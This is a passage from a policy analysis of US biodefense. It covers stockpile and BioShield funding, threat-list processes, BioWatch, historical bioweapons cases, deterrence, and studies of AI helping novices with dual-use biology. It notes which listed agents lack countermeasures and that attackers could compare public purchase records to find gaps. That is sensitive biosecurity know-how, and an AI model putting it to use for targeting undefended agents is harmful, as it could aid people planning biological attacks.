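ASPR's "flat" funding is also lower than what Congress provided for 2026, because ASPR used the president's proposal for that year, which called for large cuts. The Congressional Research Service's *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* lists the enacted figures.

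| Account, fiscal year 2026 | Proposed | Enacted |
|---|---|---|
| BARDA | $654m | $1,050m |
| Project BioShield | $725m | $850m |
| Strategic National Stockpile | $750m | $1,000m |

Congress gave these three accounts $771 million more than the president had requested. If it did the same in each of the next three years, the gap would shrink by about $2.3 billion, to roughly $31 billion. The stockpile's part of the gap would fall from $4.2 billion to $3.5 billion.

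### What decays in digital defenses

Digital defenses also lose their value without upkeep, even though software doesn't physically spoil. Many security tools use detection rules that match patterns from earlier attacks. Attackers change their code and methods, so a rule that worked last year may miss the new version. Defenders' own systems change too, and an old rule can start raising false alarms until staff learn to ignore it.

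A tool that was secure when a funder paid for it can also become unsafe without any change to its code, because most programs rely on components that other people wrote. When someone finds a flaw in a component, every program that contains it may need an update. If the component's developers have stopped supporting it, they may never release a fix, and the program's owner has to replace the component or repair it alone.

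Much of this work depends on the time of a few maintainers, many of them volunteers, who review changes and release fixes. In 2024 an engineer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool included in many versions of the Linux operating system. Someone had spent years gaining the trust of the tool's overworked maintainer and had become a co-maintainer.

The replacement formula gives a rough estimate of the staff time needed. Suppose a public body maintains 1,000 detection rules that stay useful for two years on average. It has to replace 500 a year, and if each takes four hours to write and test, that is 2,000 hours, or about one full-time job. If attackers used AI to change their methods four times as fast, maintaining the same number of rules would take about four people, unless AI also made the rules quicker to write.

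One small team can write detection rules for thousands of organizations. But the rules don't come with expiration dates, so users may not find out that one has stopped working until an attack gets through.

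## Did the programs prepare for the right threats?

A stockpile can be full and in date but still hold the wrong products. From 2015 to 2021, the US government spent most of its regular stockpile money on products for anthrax and smallpox, but most of the outbreaks it has dealt with since 2001 involved other diseases.

### How a threat gets onto the list

The process starts at the Department of Homeland Security, which uses information from the intelligence agencies to produce two kinds of study. GAO's *National Preparedness* (2011) describes both. A terrorism risk assessment compares many agents, considering what attackers might do, how vulnerable the country is and how bad the results would be. A material threat assessment estimates how many people would be exposed in a plausible, severe attack with one agent or one class of agents. Homeland Security uses the second to decide whether to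 issue a material threat determination.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) then models how many of the exposed people would fall ill, need hospital care or die. PHEMCE uses the results to set a requirement for the type and amount of product the country needs. Officials decide what to buy only after PHEMCE has set the requirement.

The requirement therefore depends heavily on the assumed size of the attack. If each exposed person needs one course of treatment, a scenario that exposes a million people requires five times as many courses as one that exposes 200,000, even if nobody thinks an attack has become more likely. Officials can still weigh likelihood when choosing which agents to list and how to divide a limited budget. But in 2011 neither department had written procedures for producing its assessments, and health officials told GAO they wanted Homeland Security to involve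 them earlier.

The first material threat determinations covered anthrax, smallpox, botulinum toxin, and radiological and nuclear devices, according to The Pink Sheet's *BioShield Starts Process For Countermeasure Acquisition For Four Bioterror Threats*. The current list, ASPR's *PHEMCE Priority Threats*, also marks plague, tularemia, typhus, Ebola, Marburg, the SARS coronaviruses and several chemicals as material threats. Pandemic influenza and "emerging infectious diseases" are PHEMCE priorities but have no determination.

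The government still mostly stocks products for the threats it chose first. Of the 13 products that ASPR has moved or may move from BioShield to the stockpile's budget by 2029, ten are for those four threats and three are for Ebola.

### Should BioShield money depend on the list?

BARDA can spend BioShield money only on threats that have a material threat determination. The *FY2026 Appropriations Request* (2025) from the Alliance for Biosecurity, an industry group, puts BioShield's 2025 funding at $825 million. That was about 38% of the total for BARDA's three main accounts. The other two cover advanced development and pandemic influenza.

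BARDA can't use BioShield money against a new pathogen until Homeland Security has assessed it and issued a determination. Nobody could have done that for the virus that causes COVID-19 before it emerged. The list of agents with determinations can also miss one that another country is developing in secret. To buy a broad product with BioShield money, BARDA has to tie it to a listed agent. For example, ASPR's budget plan lists Nuzyra, an antibiotic that doctors also prescribe for pneumonia, as an anthrax product.

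Jacob Swett and Aman Patel of Blueprint Biosecurity, a nonprofit, want Congress to remove the restriction. In rebuilding.tech's *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats*, they call the list outdated and say Homeland Security has been slow to add to it. They also want ASPR to regularly survey technologies other than drugs and vaccines. They argue that none of the government's advanced research programs covers air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet light or better respirators. IFP's *Preparing for Pandemic Preparedness Legislation* (2023) had already asked the Senate to let BioShield pay for defenses that work against several threats or unknown ones.

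Swett and Patel compare PHEMCE to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which worked almost entirely on space technology early on. They argue that if the law had confined DARPA to space, the United States might not have been the first to develop stealth aircraft or mRNA technology. The comparison supports flexible research funding better than flexible purchasing, because a research agency can try many ideas and drop most of them, while BioShield has to commit to buying a set quantity of a specific product.

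One argument for keeping the list is that it makes the government a more reliable buyer. If officials could move BioShield money to any threat, they might take it from nearly finished products whenever a new outbreak occurred. A compromise would be to reserve part of the fund for listed threats and let BARDA spend the rest more freely.

Any change would probably come through a renewal of the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act (PAHPA), the route Swett and Patel suggest. *The Future of PAHPA and National Public Health Preparedness*, from the association of state health officials (ASTHO), reports that Congress included a renewal in its 2024 end-of-year spending package, then removed it after members of Donald Trump's transition team objected to the package's size and scope. The bill that Rep. Lori Trahan's office announced in November 2026 gives Congress another chance to renew the act.

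### Where the money went

From fiscal year 2015 through 2021, HHS committed about $4.8 billion to buying countermeasures for the stockpile, not counting emergency money for COVID-19. In an October 2022 report, GAO found that nearly $3.5 billion of this, about three-quarters, went to countermeasures against anthrax and smallpox. Only about $6 million went to protective equipment such as masks and gowns. Between 2015 and 2019, the department made no purchase of protective equipment worth more than $1 million.

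Stockpile officials gave GAO several reasons for the concentration on anthrax and smallpox. Both had been priorities for years, and more products were available for them than for other threats. The stockpile held large quantities of these products and had to replace them as they expired. The products also lacked competing suppliers, which may have raised their prices. Some purchases helped keep factories open. HHS spent $1.7 billion on four anthrax and smallpox products that a 2016 review had singled out for this purpose, all from the same manufacturer.

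Most of these reasons concern the supply of products, and only one concerns how dangerous the diseases are. This suggests that spending depended on past purchases and suppliers' needs as well as on the ranking of threats. The anthrax share somewhat exaggerates how narrow the spending was, because GAO's figure includes products that also work against plague and tularemia.

The government had a process that could have corrected the balance. Each year, experts from several agencies reviewed the stockpile and scored its products on five criteria: how critical they were, how many threats they covered, how well they worked, how easy they were to maintain and how easy they were to use. Their recommendations guided purchases three years later. For example, the 2016 review covered the inventory as of March 2016, was ready in May 2017, and applied to purchases in fiscal year 2019.

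ASPR then reorganized PHEMCE, partly because of complaints that it made decisions too slowly. During the reorganization, nobody at ASPR was responsible for the reviews, and ASPR did not complete the 2017, 2018 and 2019 reviews, which would have guided purchases for 2020 through 2022. Stockpile officials instead relied on the 2016 review and instructions from the head of ASPR.

When the reviews resumed, ASPR wrote them with little outside help. It raised the recommended quantities of three types of product in the 2020 review, then reversed those increases in the 2021 review. Officials at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told GAO that the changes had no clear rationale.

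The missing reviews were a serious lapse, but they probably made little difference to the response to COVID-19. Most of the recommended products and quantities were the same in 2021 as in 2015. ASPR officials said this stability was deliberate, because companies need to know what the government will want. The three-year lead time was a bigger obstacle. Even a review that fully accounted for COVID-19 in 2020 would not normally have guided purchases until fiscal year 2023. In the timing test from the first section, that delay alone is three times as long as a 12-month adaptation buffer.

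### The emergencies that came

The table compares five outbreaks with the list and with what the stockpile had to offer.

| Outbreak | On the material threat list when it began? | What the stockpile could offer |
|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza, 2009 | No | Antivirals and respirators |
| Ebola, 2014–2016 | Yes | Protective equipment and staff, but no licensed vaccine or treatment |
| Zika, 2016 | No | Insect repellent and prevention kits, obtained during the outbreak |
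| COVID-19, 2020 | No | 12.6 million N95 respirators, some ventilators, no testing supplies |
| Mpox, 2022 | No, but smallpox was | A smallpox vaccine and antiviral, with few vaccine doses ready to use |

Putting Ebola on the threat list did not lead to approved products against every species of the virus. The FDA has since approved a vaccine and treatments, but ASPR notes in its 2026 budget plan that they are licensed only for the Zaire species. When the plan came out in July, there was an ongoing outbreak of another species, Bundibugyo. BARDA planned to begin developing products against it "as needed" during the response.

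For COVID-19, the government had to buy most of its supplies after the emergency began. It spent about $5.5 billion of relief money on ventilators and protective equipment for the stockpile. In the five years before the pandemic, it had spent about $33 million on ventilators. By February 2022 the stockpile held 626 million N95s, about 50 times as many as in December 2019. ASPR officials told GAO that the stockpile was never meant to supply the states through a long nationwide emergency. That is a reasonable defense of its managers, but it doesn't settle whether the government should have given them a different job. A workshop that HHS requested in 2016 had already discussed whether the stockpile put too much emphasis on deliberate attacks.

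The list has also helped in natural outbreaks. Ethiopia confirmed its first Marburg outbreak on November 14, 2025, and a week later asked the United States for an experimental vaccine and treatment that BARDA was funding. A vaccine trial began on December 8, just over three weeks after that confirmation. It vaccinated 527 people before ending for lack of new cases, so it couldn't show whether the vaccine worked. But BARDA had a candidate to send only because it had paid for development before the outbreak.

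Even the anthrax products are occasionally used. ASPR sent vaccine to people who may have been exposed while examining dead cattle in Wyoming in 2024 and in Utah in 2026. Such cases need very few doses, so they do little to justify the size of the stockpile.

### BioWatch and the limits of looking for known agents

The government also used a list of agents to detect attacks. In 2003 Homeland Security launched BioWatch, a network of air samplers that came to cover more than 30 metropolitan areas. Staff normally collect the samplers' filters once a day, and a laboratory tests them for DNA from a handful of agents. The system will miss any agent the laboratory doesn't test for. Companies that screen DNA orders against lists of known dangerous sequences face a similar problem.

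BioWatch is also slow. If staff collect the filters every 24 hours and the laboratory takes another 12, a result arrives between 12 and 36 hours after the release. A result that late could still be useful for anthrax, because people usually take days to fall ill and antibiotics can protect them in the meantime. But the network could miss a small release or one inside a building, because a sampler can only detect what drifts past it. Federal auditors concluded in 2015 that Homeland Security lacked reliable information about what kinds of attack BioWatch could detect.

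False alarms have been another weakness. In October 2003, samplers in Houston picked up DNA from the bacterium that causes tularemia. The bacterium lives naturally in animals and the environment, and investigators found no sign of an attack. Homeland Security has objected to calling such results false alarms, because the laboratory correctly identified the DNA. But a mayor deciding whether to hand out antibiotics needs to know whether someone has attacked the city.

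False alarms are hard to avoid when a network runs many tests. If it tests 600 filters a day, or 219,000 a year, and one test in 20,000 wrongly indicates an attack, it will produce about 11 false alarms a year. If an attack happens once every 20 years, officials will see about 220 false alarms for each attack. They will sensibly wait for other evidence before acting, and lose some of the time the system was supposed to save.

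Homeland Security planned to replace the daily collection with machines that would test the air themselves and report within hours. It canceled this plan in 2014, after estimates of its lifetime cost reached $5.8 billion. The next attempt, Biological Detection for the 21st Century, was to use sensors that continuously monitor the air for unusual biological material, which would make detection less dependent on a list. But pollen, soil and diesel exhaust can produce signals similar to those of a dangerous agent. In May 2021, GAO found that Homeland Security had not followed best practices in assessing whether the technology was ready.

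### Did officials exaggerate the threat?

Milton Leitenberg, an arms control scholar at the University of Maryland, argued in a 2005 study for the US Army War College that officials and experts had greatly exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism. They concentrated on what terrorists might do in theory, he argued, and didn't pay enough attention to how little terrorist groups had achieved in practice. Leitenberg also thought the warnings could be harmful. In a 1999 memo, an al-Qaeda leader wrote that the group had become interested in biological weapons after its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

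Some official warnings did not come true. In 2008 a commission set up by Congress predicted that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, and thought a biological weapon more likely than a nuclear one. No mass-casualty biological attack followed. One failed prediction is weak evidence that the commission misjudged the risk, because an event with a 60% chance still fails to happen 40% of the time. A long series of failed predictions would be much stronger evidence.

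Supporters of the programs compare them to insurance, which can be worth buying even if the buyer never makes a claim. They are right that a lack of attacks doesn't prove the programs were a waste, but the programs could still have cost too much or prepared for the wrong threats.

The next table shows how little can be concluded from years without a large biological attack. It assumes that each year has the same, independent chance of such an attack. The last column uses the roughly $500 million a year that HHS spent on anthrax and smallpox products from 2015 to 2021.

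| Assumed chance of a large attack each year | Chance of 25 years without one | Harm the products must prevent per attack to be worth the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | $500 billion |
| 1% | 78% | $50 billion |
| 5% | 28% | $10 billion |
| 10% | 7% | $5 billion |

Twenty-five quiet years are a good reason to doubt that the yearly chance of an attack was as high as 10%, but they would be unsurprising at either 1% or 0.1%. Someone who began by thinking these two equally likely should now favor 0.1% only slightly, by about 56% to 44%. Yet the difference matters a great deal for the budget. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, the products would have to save 5,000 lives per attack to justify their cost at 1%, and 50,000 at 0.1%. The stockpile may also have discouraged attacks, which would make the quiet years even harder to interpret.

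Better evidence would come from what officials knew when they made their decisions. Intelligence records might show that they ignored good reasons to think an attack was unlikely, or that they based requirements on scenarios their own experts found implausible. It would also help to compare the protection added by the last million doses with what the same money could have bought elsewhere.

According to GAO, the government's own reviews had proposed cutting its anthrax vaccine holdings to fit the budget, and the 2015 review proposed cutting anthrax antibiotics too. Meanwhile, the department was spending almost nothing on respirators, even though the 2009 pandemic had used up most of its supply. This suggests that the department put too much of a limited budget into anthrax and too little into supplies that would help in many emergencies, though it doesn't show that stocking anthrax vaccine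 was wrong.

Supporters of the smallpox purchases can also point to 2022, when the smallpox vaccine and antiviral were available for mpox, although 28 million earlier doses of the vaccine had expired by then. The benefit was real, but it depended on the two viruses being closely related, and the next outbreak may come from a virus unrelated to any the stockpile covers. Mpox is therefore a better argument for products that cover a whole family of viruses than for stockpiling against particular agents.

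### The shift to broader defenses

Officials now say they want to move in that direction. In ASPR's budget plan, the agencies say they need $66.9 billion for 2025 through 2029. About 65% of that is for threat-agnostic work, defenses against several threats, and emerging diseases.

| Part of the stated need | Five-year amount |
|---|---|
| Threat-agnostic and multi-threat work | $22.5bn |
| Pandemic influenza | $15.7bn |
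| Drugs for resistant bacteria and fungi | $4.5bn |
| Other priority virus families | $1.4bn |
| *For comparison: anthrax and smallpox* | *$3.7bn* |

The 65% figure overstates the shift. More than a third of that money is for influenza, a specific and familiar threat. Work that is threat-agnostic or covers several threats makes up about a third of the total need. ASPR also says BARDA's current funding does not allow it to buy products for emerging diseases. The National Institutes of Health warns that its figures are too high, because its infectious disease institute no longer treats biodefense as a separate research priority.

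Broad defenses are harder for an attacker to get around, and many also have ordinary uses. If hospitals buy a new antibiotic or diagnostic test every year, the government doesn't have to support the manufacturer alone. IFP suggested in a 2023 letter that the stockpile could hold ingredients for adaptable vaccines and tests, which manufacturers would turn into specific products once they knew the threat. One of its main examples was mRNA technology, which BARDA began to stop developing two years later.

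However, a broad product may protect less well against any particular agent. For instance, ASPR hopes that better seasonal flu vaccines could provide "some protection" against new flu viruses. Suppose a specific vaccine prevents 90% of deaths from one agent and does nothing against others, while a broad treatment prevents 40% of deaths from any agent. The specific vaccine is the better choice only if there is more than a 44% chance that the next emergency will involve its agent (0.4 / 0.9). The chance might be that high for a natural flu pandemic, but this is less likely for an attack if the attacker can find out what the government has stocked and choose a different agent.

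Broad and specific defenses can work together. Respirators can reduce infections in the first weeks, while doctors identify the pathogen and a company makes a vaccine against it. Deciding how to split the money between the two kinds of defense is hard. A program that funded only broad defenses might give up very effective protection against smallpox, one of the few listed agents that could cause a pandemic.

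Broad defenses are also harder to write into a contract. For an anthrax vaccine, the government can specify the number of doses, the shelf life and the level of antibodies that the vaccine must produce. It can less easily specify what a company must deliver to show that its technology works against a disease that doesn't exist yet. Approval is harder too, because the FDA normally approves a drug or vaccine for a named disease, and developers need that disease, in people or animals, to test the product.

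One solution is for the government to give several companies the genetic sequence of a virus they have not seen before, and pay those that produce a set number of good-quality doses by a deadline. For influenza, HHS already aims to have finished vaccine ready to distribute within 12 weeks of declaring a pandemic. BARDA also wants to fund yearly production runs to test how quickly its manufacturers can respond. A test with an unfamiliar virus would measure speed and manufacturing skill, but it couldn't show that the vaccine would protect people against the disease.

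## Did biodefense match what attackers were developing?

The best evidence on this question comes from four cases: the Soviet weapons program, Iraq's program in 1991, the failed attacks by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, and the anthrax letters of 2001. These cases show when defenders learned what an attacker had and whether the defenses at the time covered it. All four came before Congress created Project BioShield in 2004, so they can't show whether BioShield's products would have worked.

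| Case | What the attacker had | When defenders learned of it | Defense ready at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet program | Large secret program from the early 1970s | Scale clear only from 1989 to 1992 | Little for civilians |
| Iraq, 1991 | Filled bombs and missile warheads | Suspected in 1990, admitted in 1995 | Anthrax vaccine for about a fifth of US troops |
| Aum Shinrikyo, 1990–1995 | Material that didn't work | After police raids in 1995 | None, because nobody noticed the attacks |
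| Anthrax letters, 2001 | A small amount of lethal powder | 16 days after the first mailing | Antibiotics |

### The Soviet program

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and soon began expanding its program in secret. At its height the program employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at institutes that claimed to do civilian research. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American intelligence suspected a weapons accident, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found their explanation plausible for years.

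The West learned the scale of the program from two senior scientists who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek moved to the United States in 1992. Both described work on strains that resist standard antibiotics, and Alibek also described large stocks of smallpox virus. Outsiders have not been able to confirm all of Alibek's claims, but Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, acknowledged in 1992 that the program had existed.

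Meanwhile, American defenses had been shrinking. President Nixon ended the US offensive program in 1969, and Kadlec writes that the decision moved most medical defense work from the Pentagon to the civilian health department, which never got the authority or money to do it. The Pentagon's remaining research produced nothing the FDA could license. The United States stopped routine smallpox vaccination in 1972, and by 2001 it had about 15 million doses of the old vaccine, enough for one American in 19.

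In the timing test from the first section, Western governments took about 16 years just to recognize the threat. The national stockpile came ten years after Pasechnik's defection. Secrecy caused most of the first delay, but governments already knew about the threat during the second.

### Iraq in 1991

Before the Gulf War, American intelligence correctly suspected that Iraq had anthrax and botulinum toxin. Iraq had also filled weapons with aflatoxin, a poison for which no vaccine existed, though its military value was doubtful. Iraq admitted to these weapons only in 1995, after denying them to United Nations inspectors for four years.

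The correct warning came too late to protect most of the troops. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and the air war began five and a half months later, but a full course of the licensed anthrax vaccine took 18 months. According to Kadlec, the Pentagon had limited stocks, manufacturers couldn't supply everything it needed, and legal and medical problems delayed the use of what it had. About 150,000 of the nearly 700,000 American troops in the region (roughly 21%) got at least one dose of anthrax vaccine. Only about 8,000 got a botulinum toxin vaccine, which the FDA had not licensed.

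### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried several times between 1990 and 1995 to spread botulinum toxin or anthrax in the Tokyo area, but nobody is known to have fallen ill. The cult had money, laboratories and members with scientific training, yet scientists who later examined a sample from a 1993 attempt found a harmless strain of anthrax. It did succeed with a chemical weapon, the nerve agent sarin, which it released on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

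The police discovered Aum Shinrikyo's attempted biological attacks only when they investigated its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway. Neighbors had complained of a foul smell in 1993, but health officials did not connect it with a weapon. A stockpile of treatments would not have helped, because nobody knew there was anything to treat. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed imprisoned members of the cult, concluded in 2011 that it had found chemical weapons easier to make than biological ones.

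### The 2001 letters

The first anthrax letters were postmarked September 18, 2001, and doctors diagnosed the first victim on October 4. The attacker mailed more letters five days later. Five of the 22 people who fell ill died.

Ordinary antibiotics were the defense that worked. Officials advised about 10,000 people to take them for 60 days, and none of those who did is known to have developed anthrax. The vaccine played almost no part. Its only licensed manufacturer couldn't release new doses until the FDA approved its renovated factory in January 2002.

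The antibiotics also reached some people too late. Senate staff began taking them on October 15, the day someone in a senator's office opened one of the letters. Two workers at the postal center that had handled the letter died. Officials hadn't expected a sealed envelope to endanger the people who sorted it, so workers there didn't start antibiotics until October 21.

### How much of the threat list has a defense?

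The Congressional Research Service found in 2014 that BioShield had bought nothing against eight of the agents with material threat determinations. Doctors could already treat some of the eight, such as plague, with ordinary antibiotics, so the count overstates the gap. The three with no vaccine or treatment approved in the United States were Ebola, Marburg, and Junin, a South American virus that also causes hemorrhagic fever.

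BARDA says its BioShield products address six of the 17 material threats listed in ASPR's *PHEMCE High-Priority Threats* (2024), counting ordinary and drug-resistant anthrax as one.

| | 2014 | Latest lists |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with no BioShield product | 8 | Up to 11 |
| Agents with no approved vaccine or treatment at all | At least 3 | At least 1 (Marburg) |

The first row has grown mainly because the list now includes opioids and the coronaviruses behind SARS and COVID-19, for which the country has products that BioShield didn't buy. The figure of 11 may be too high, since BARDA's summary doesn't name every product. Only Ebola left the second row because of new products, and those cover just one species of the virus. Junin left because it is no longer on the list. Glanders and melioidosis, two related bacterial diseases, are hard to classify because doctors treat them with ordinary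 antibiotics, while ASPR and other agencies are still working on drugs for melioidosis.

The military had larger gaps. GAO's *Biological Defense* (2014) reports that the Pentagon received $4.3 billion for countermeasures against biological agents from 2001 through 2013. The Pentagon had approved products against two of the 19 agents on its threat list and had nothing even in research against nine. Pentagon officials told GAO that a new countermeasure costs $1.2 billion on average, including failed attempts. At that price, one product for each of the other 17 agents would cost about $20 billion, or some 60 years of funding at the 2001–2013 rate.

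In 2001, the Pentagon also dropped two agents from its list of threats to prepare for, and it restored them in 2012. GAO estimates that a countermeasure usually takes about 12 years to develop, so work on those two agents could have been nearly finished by 2012 if it had continued.

An attacker looking for an agent without a defense can learn a good deal by comparing published threats with published products. The Congressional Research Service lists BioShield's purchases by disease, number of doses and supplier. But ASPR gives its stockpile review to Congress and not to the public, because the quantities are sensitive, and the Pentagon classifies the names of the agents on its list.

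More secrecy would leave companies unsure what to develop and hide the gaps from members of Congress and outside experts who might argue for filling them. Attackers could plausibly choose an agent by studying American purchases, but none of the four is known to have done so.

### The Pentagon's attempt to get ahead

In 2006 the Pentagon set up the Transformational Medical Technologies Initiative to break away from developing one drug for each agent. Defense Media Network's *Transformational Medical Technologies* gives the reasoning: an enemy could engineer a new agent in much less time than the United States needed to develop, license and produce a treatment. The Pentagon planned to spend $1.5 billion over five years. The Department of Defense's *Transformational Medical Technologies Initiative*, a report to Congress from the program's second year, set these goals for the same period:

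- at least two technologies for identifying an unknown pathogen and quickly developing a countermeasure;
- the genetic sequences of all the relevant threat agents;
- applications to begin human trials of at least two broad-spectrum drugs, one against viruses such as Ebola and one against bacteria that live inside human cells.

The budget for the Pentagon's initiative to protect against biological attacks grew from $74 million in 2006 to a planned $301 million in 2009. By September 2011 the initiative had three drugs in clinical trials, according to Check Hayden's *Pentagon Retreats from Biological Attacks Protection Initiative*. Each was designed for a single pathogen, and none was an antibiotic. All three came from AVI BioPharma, a small company that had never had a drug approved. By then the Pentagon was folding the initiative into its other research.

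The program's clearest success was speed. In a 2009 exercise, AVI produced a candidate drug against H1N1 flu in seven days. But PBS reported in 2015 that such exercises made only enough of the drug to treat one patient. AVI's former chief executive said nobody had funded the manufacturing to make thousands of doses. The program had cut the time to design a drug to days, but testing and production still took years.

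For example, in October 2012 the Pentagon stopped paying for the Ebola drug, citing costs, after spending more than $89 million on the company's Ebola and Marburg work. In the summer of 2014, during the West African epidemic that killed more than 11,300 people, the company had enough of the drug left for about two dozen patients. Nobody knows whether the drug worked in people, so we can't conclude that the cancellation led to many deaths. The drug had saved 60% to 80% of infected monkeys. A rival drug from the same initiative had saved 100%, but then failed to show a benefit in patients in Sierra Leone.

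By 2015 the FDA had not licensed any of the initiative's drugs, but it would be harsh to judge the program on that alone, because it lasted about five years and a countermeasure usually takes 12. David Hough, who managed it, told Check Hayden that it was always a high-risk effort and that it had left the country better able to respond to an engineered agent. The Pentagon kept pursuing the idea, and 13 of its 43 candidate countermeasures in 2014 used technologies that might work against several threats. But the initiative missed its own goal of getting broad-spectrum drugs to human trials, and the Pentagon broke it up before anyone could learn whether it would have succeeded with more time.

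### When defensive research creates risk

In August 2008 the FBI named Bruce Ivins as the sender of the 2001 letters. Ivins was an anthrax vaccine researcher at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, and had died a week earlier, before prosecutors could charge him. The FBI had spent years investigating another scientist who had worked there, but later cleared him. It closed the letters case in 2010.

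Much of the scientific evidence concerned a flask of anthrax spores in Ivins's care. The powder in the letters contained several rare genetic variants. The FBI collected more than 1,000 samples from laboratories that held the same strain and tested them for four of these variants. Eight samples had all four, and the FBI traced all eight to the flask.

In 2011 a committee of the National Academies reviewed this work at the FBI's request. It found the genetic evidence consistent with the flask being the source, but concluded that the science alone could not settle where the anthrax came from. The same variants might have arisen separately in another large batch. The FBI had also relied on laboratories to choose and submit their own samples, so its collection may not have been representative. Someone must also have grown more spores, so those in the letters had not come straight from the flask.

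The committee did not examine the FBI's other evidence, such as Ivins's late hours alone in the laboratory before the mailings, and it took no position on guilt. The FBI replied that its case had never relied on science alone. There is therefore more doubt about whether Ivins was responsible than about the kind of laboratory the material came from. The Army had supplied this strain to other laboratories for vaccine research, so defensive research probably provided the starting material, whoever sent the letters.

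The response to the attacks gave more people access to dangerous agents. Kadlec counts 56 academic centers and public health agencies that began researching new countermeasures after a 2002 law increased funding. Suppose one in 100,000 people with access would misuse an agent each year. The chance of misuse would be about 1% a year with 1,000 people and almost 10% with 10,000. The rate is made up, but the risk grows with the number of people unless screening and security also improve.

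Biodefense research also carries a risk of accidents. In 2004 a virologist at Fort Detrick was working with mice infected with Ebola when a needle went through her glove. She spent 21 days in isolation but had not been infected.

Defensive work can also look like preparation for an attack. After 2001 the Fort Detrick institute expanded its work on what GAO calls "biological threat characterization", or research into how dangerous an agent could be. A foreign government can't easily tell what such research is for. Vaccines are ambiguous too, because a country that plans to use a biological weapon needs to protect its own people first. Kadlec notes that the United States developed medical defenses during the Second World War partly to protect its own weapons researchers. Alibek later said that Soviet scientists believed the Americans had never really given up their program.

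Closing such laboratories would not necessarily make the country safer. The Fort Detrick institute helped analyze the powder in 2001, and developers can't test a vaccine against a dangerous agent without access to it. But the risks are a reason to concentrate the work in fewer places and to favor defenses such as respirators, which engineers can improve without handling live pathogens.

### Do stockpiles deter attacks?

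A stockpile could deter an attacker by making an attack less rewarding. Suppose an attack would kill 1,000 people without the stockpile, which would save 700 of them. The stockpile would deter someone who would attack to kill 1,000 people but not to kill 300. But this works only if the attacker knows about the stockpile, believes it would reach people in time, and has no other agent or method that would do as well. Someone who mainly wants to cause fear or disruption may not care about the difference in deaths.

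The four cases offer little support for this kind of deterrence. Iraq had weapons ready and faced a mostly unvaccinated army, yet it didn't use them. The United States had warned of severe retaliation, and Tariq Aziz, Iraq's foreign minister during the war, told UN inspectors in 1995 that Iraq had understood this as a nuclear threat. If Aziz was telling the truth, Iraq held back because it feared punishment, and the vaccine had little effect on its decision. The Soviet Union responded to existing medicines by developing strains that could resist them, so the defenses influenced which weapon it built. Nothing suggests that Aum Shinrikyo considered medical defenses.

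The 2001 attacker knew about the treatment, because some of the letters included an instruction to take penicillin. If the FBI is right that Ivins was the attacker, he also understood anthrax defenses better than almost anyone. Prosecutors argued that his motive came from the defensive program itself, because he feared for the future of the anthrax vaccine program and hoped an attack would revive support for it.

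Al-Qaeda also pursued a weapon for which a vaccine already existed. Documents found in Afghanistan after the US invasion showed that it had built a laboratory in Kandahar and was trying to produce anthrax, although the United States had licensed an anthrax vaccine in 1970. This evidence is weaker than it looks because almost no American civilians had received the vaccine and the large stockpile did not yet exist.

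Deterrence is more plausible where people are protected in advance. An enemy has little reason to use anthrax on troops who have all been vaccinated against it, though it might use something else. A civilian stockpile is less likely to deter an attacker, who can hope that the medicine will arrive late. Kadlec points to the long dispute over who sent the 2001 anthrax letters as evidence that it is also hard to deter attacks by threatening retaliation when nobody can be sure of the culprit.

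### Why quiet years can't give a success rate

We can't calculate what share of attacks biodefense has prevented, because nobody knows how many would have happened without it. An attack requires someone who wants to carry it out, has the skill, and isn't deterred, and each of these conditions was missing in at least one known case. Aum Shinrikyo had the intent but not the skill. Iraq had usable weapons but was apparently deterred by the threat of retaliation. The Soviet Union had far more skill than either, but there is no evidence that it meant to use its weapons outside a major war.

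The next table gives three hypothetical explanations for a decade without an attack. The expected number of attacks is the number of groups that want to attack, multiplied by the share with the skill to do it and the share that a stockpile doesn't deter.

| Explanation | Groups that want to attack, per decade | Share with the skill | Share not deterred | Expected attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of intent | 0.2 | 50% | 100% | 0.1 |
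| Lack of skill | 10 | 1% | 100% | 0.1 |
| Deterrence by the stockpile | 2 | 50% | 10% | 0.1 |

All three rows give about a 90% chance of a decade without an attack, so such a decade is not evidence for one row over another. But the stockpile's value differs greatly between them. In the last row, the stockpile prevents 90% of attacks, and the country could expect one attack per decade without it. In the other two rows, it prevents none, although it could still save lives if an attack happened.

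Captured documents and interviews with former members of weapons programs are more informative than the count of attacks, because they can show why a group gave up or failed. They are also rare, and they come mostly from groups that the authorities caught. Which explanation is right also matters for estimating future risk. If the share of groups with the skill in the second row rose tenfold, perhaps because AI helped them, the expected number of attacks would rise from one per century to one per decade, and the earlier lack of attacks would not have helped anyone foresee the increase.

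## Can biodefense keep up with AI-enabled biological threats?

AI could help more people carry out known kinds of biological attack, and it could help skilled groups design new agents. A country can stockpile drugs and vaccines against known agents, but new ones require threat-agnostic defenses, which work regardless of the agent used.

Researchers studied both dangers in 2025 and 2026. AI helped people a great deal with problems they could solve at a computer. It helped much less in the one large laboratory trial, but the models tested in that trial are now more than a year old.

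### Can novices use what AI knows?

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026). A high score doesn't guarantee that a beginner can get correct answers from the model and use them, so two groups of researchers tested whether beginners could.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people with little biology experience difficult problems to solve on a computer. Participants who could use AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). Experts without AI had also taken four of the eight problem sets, and novices with AI beat them on three. The AI models often did better alone than with a novice's help. Only ten participants answered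 the written and multiple-choice questions, so those results depend heavily on a few people.

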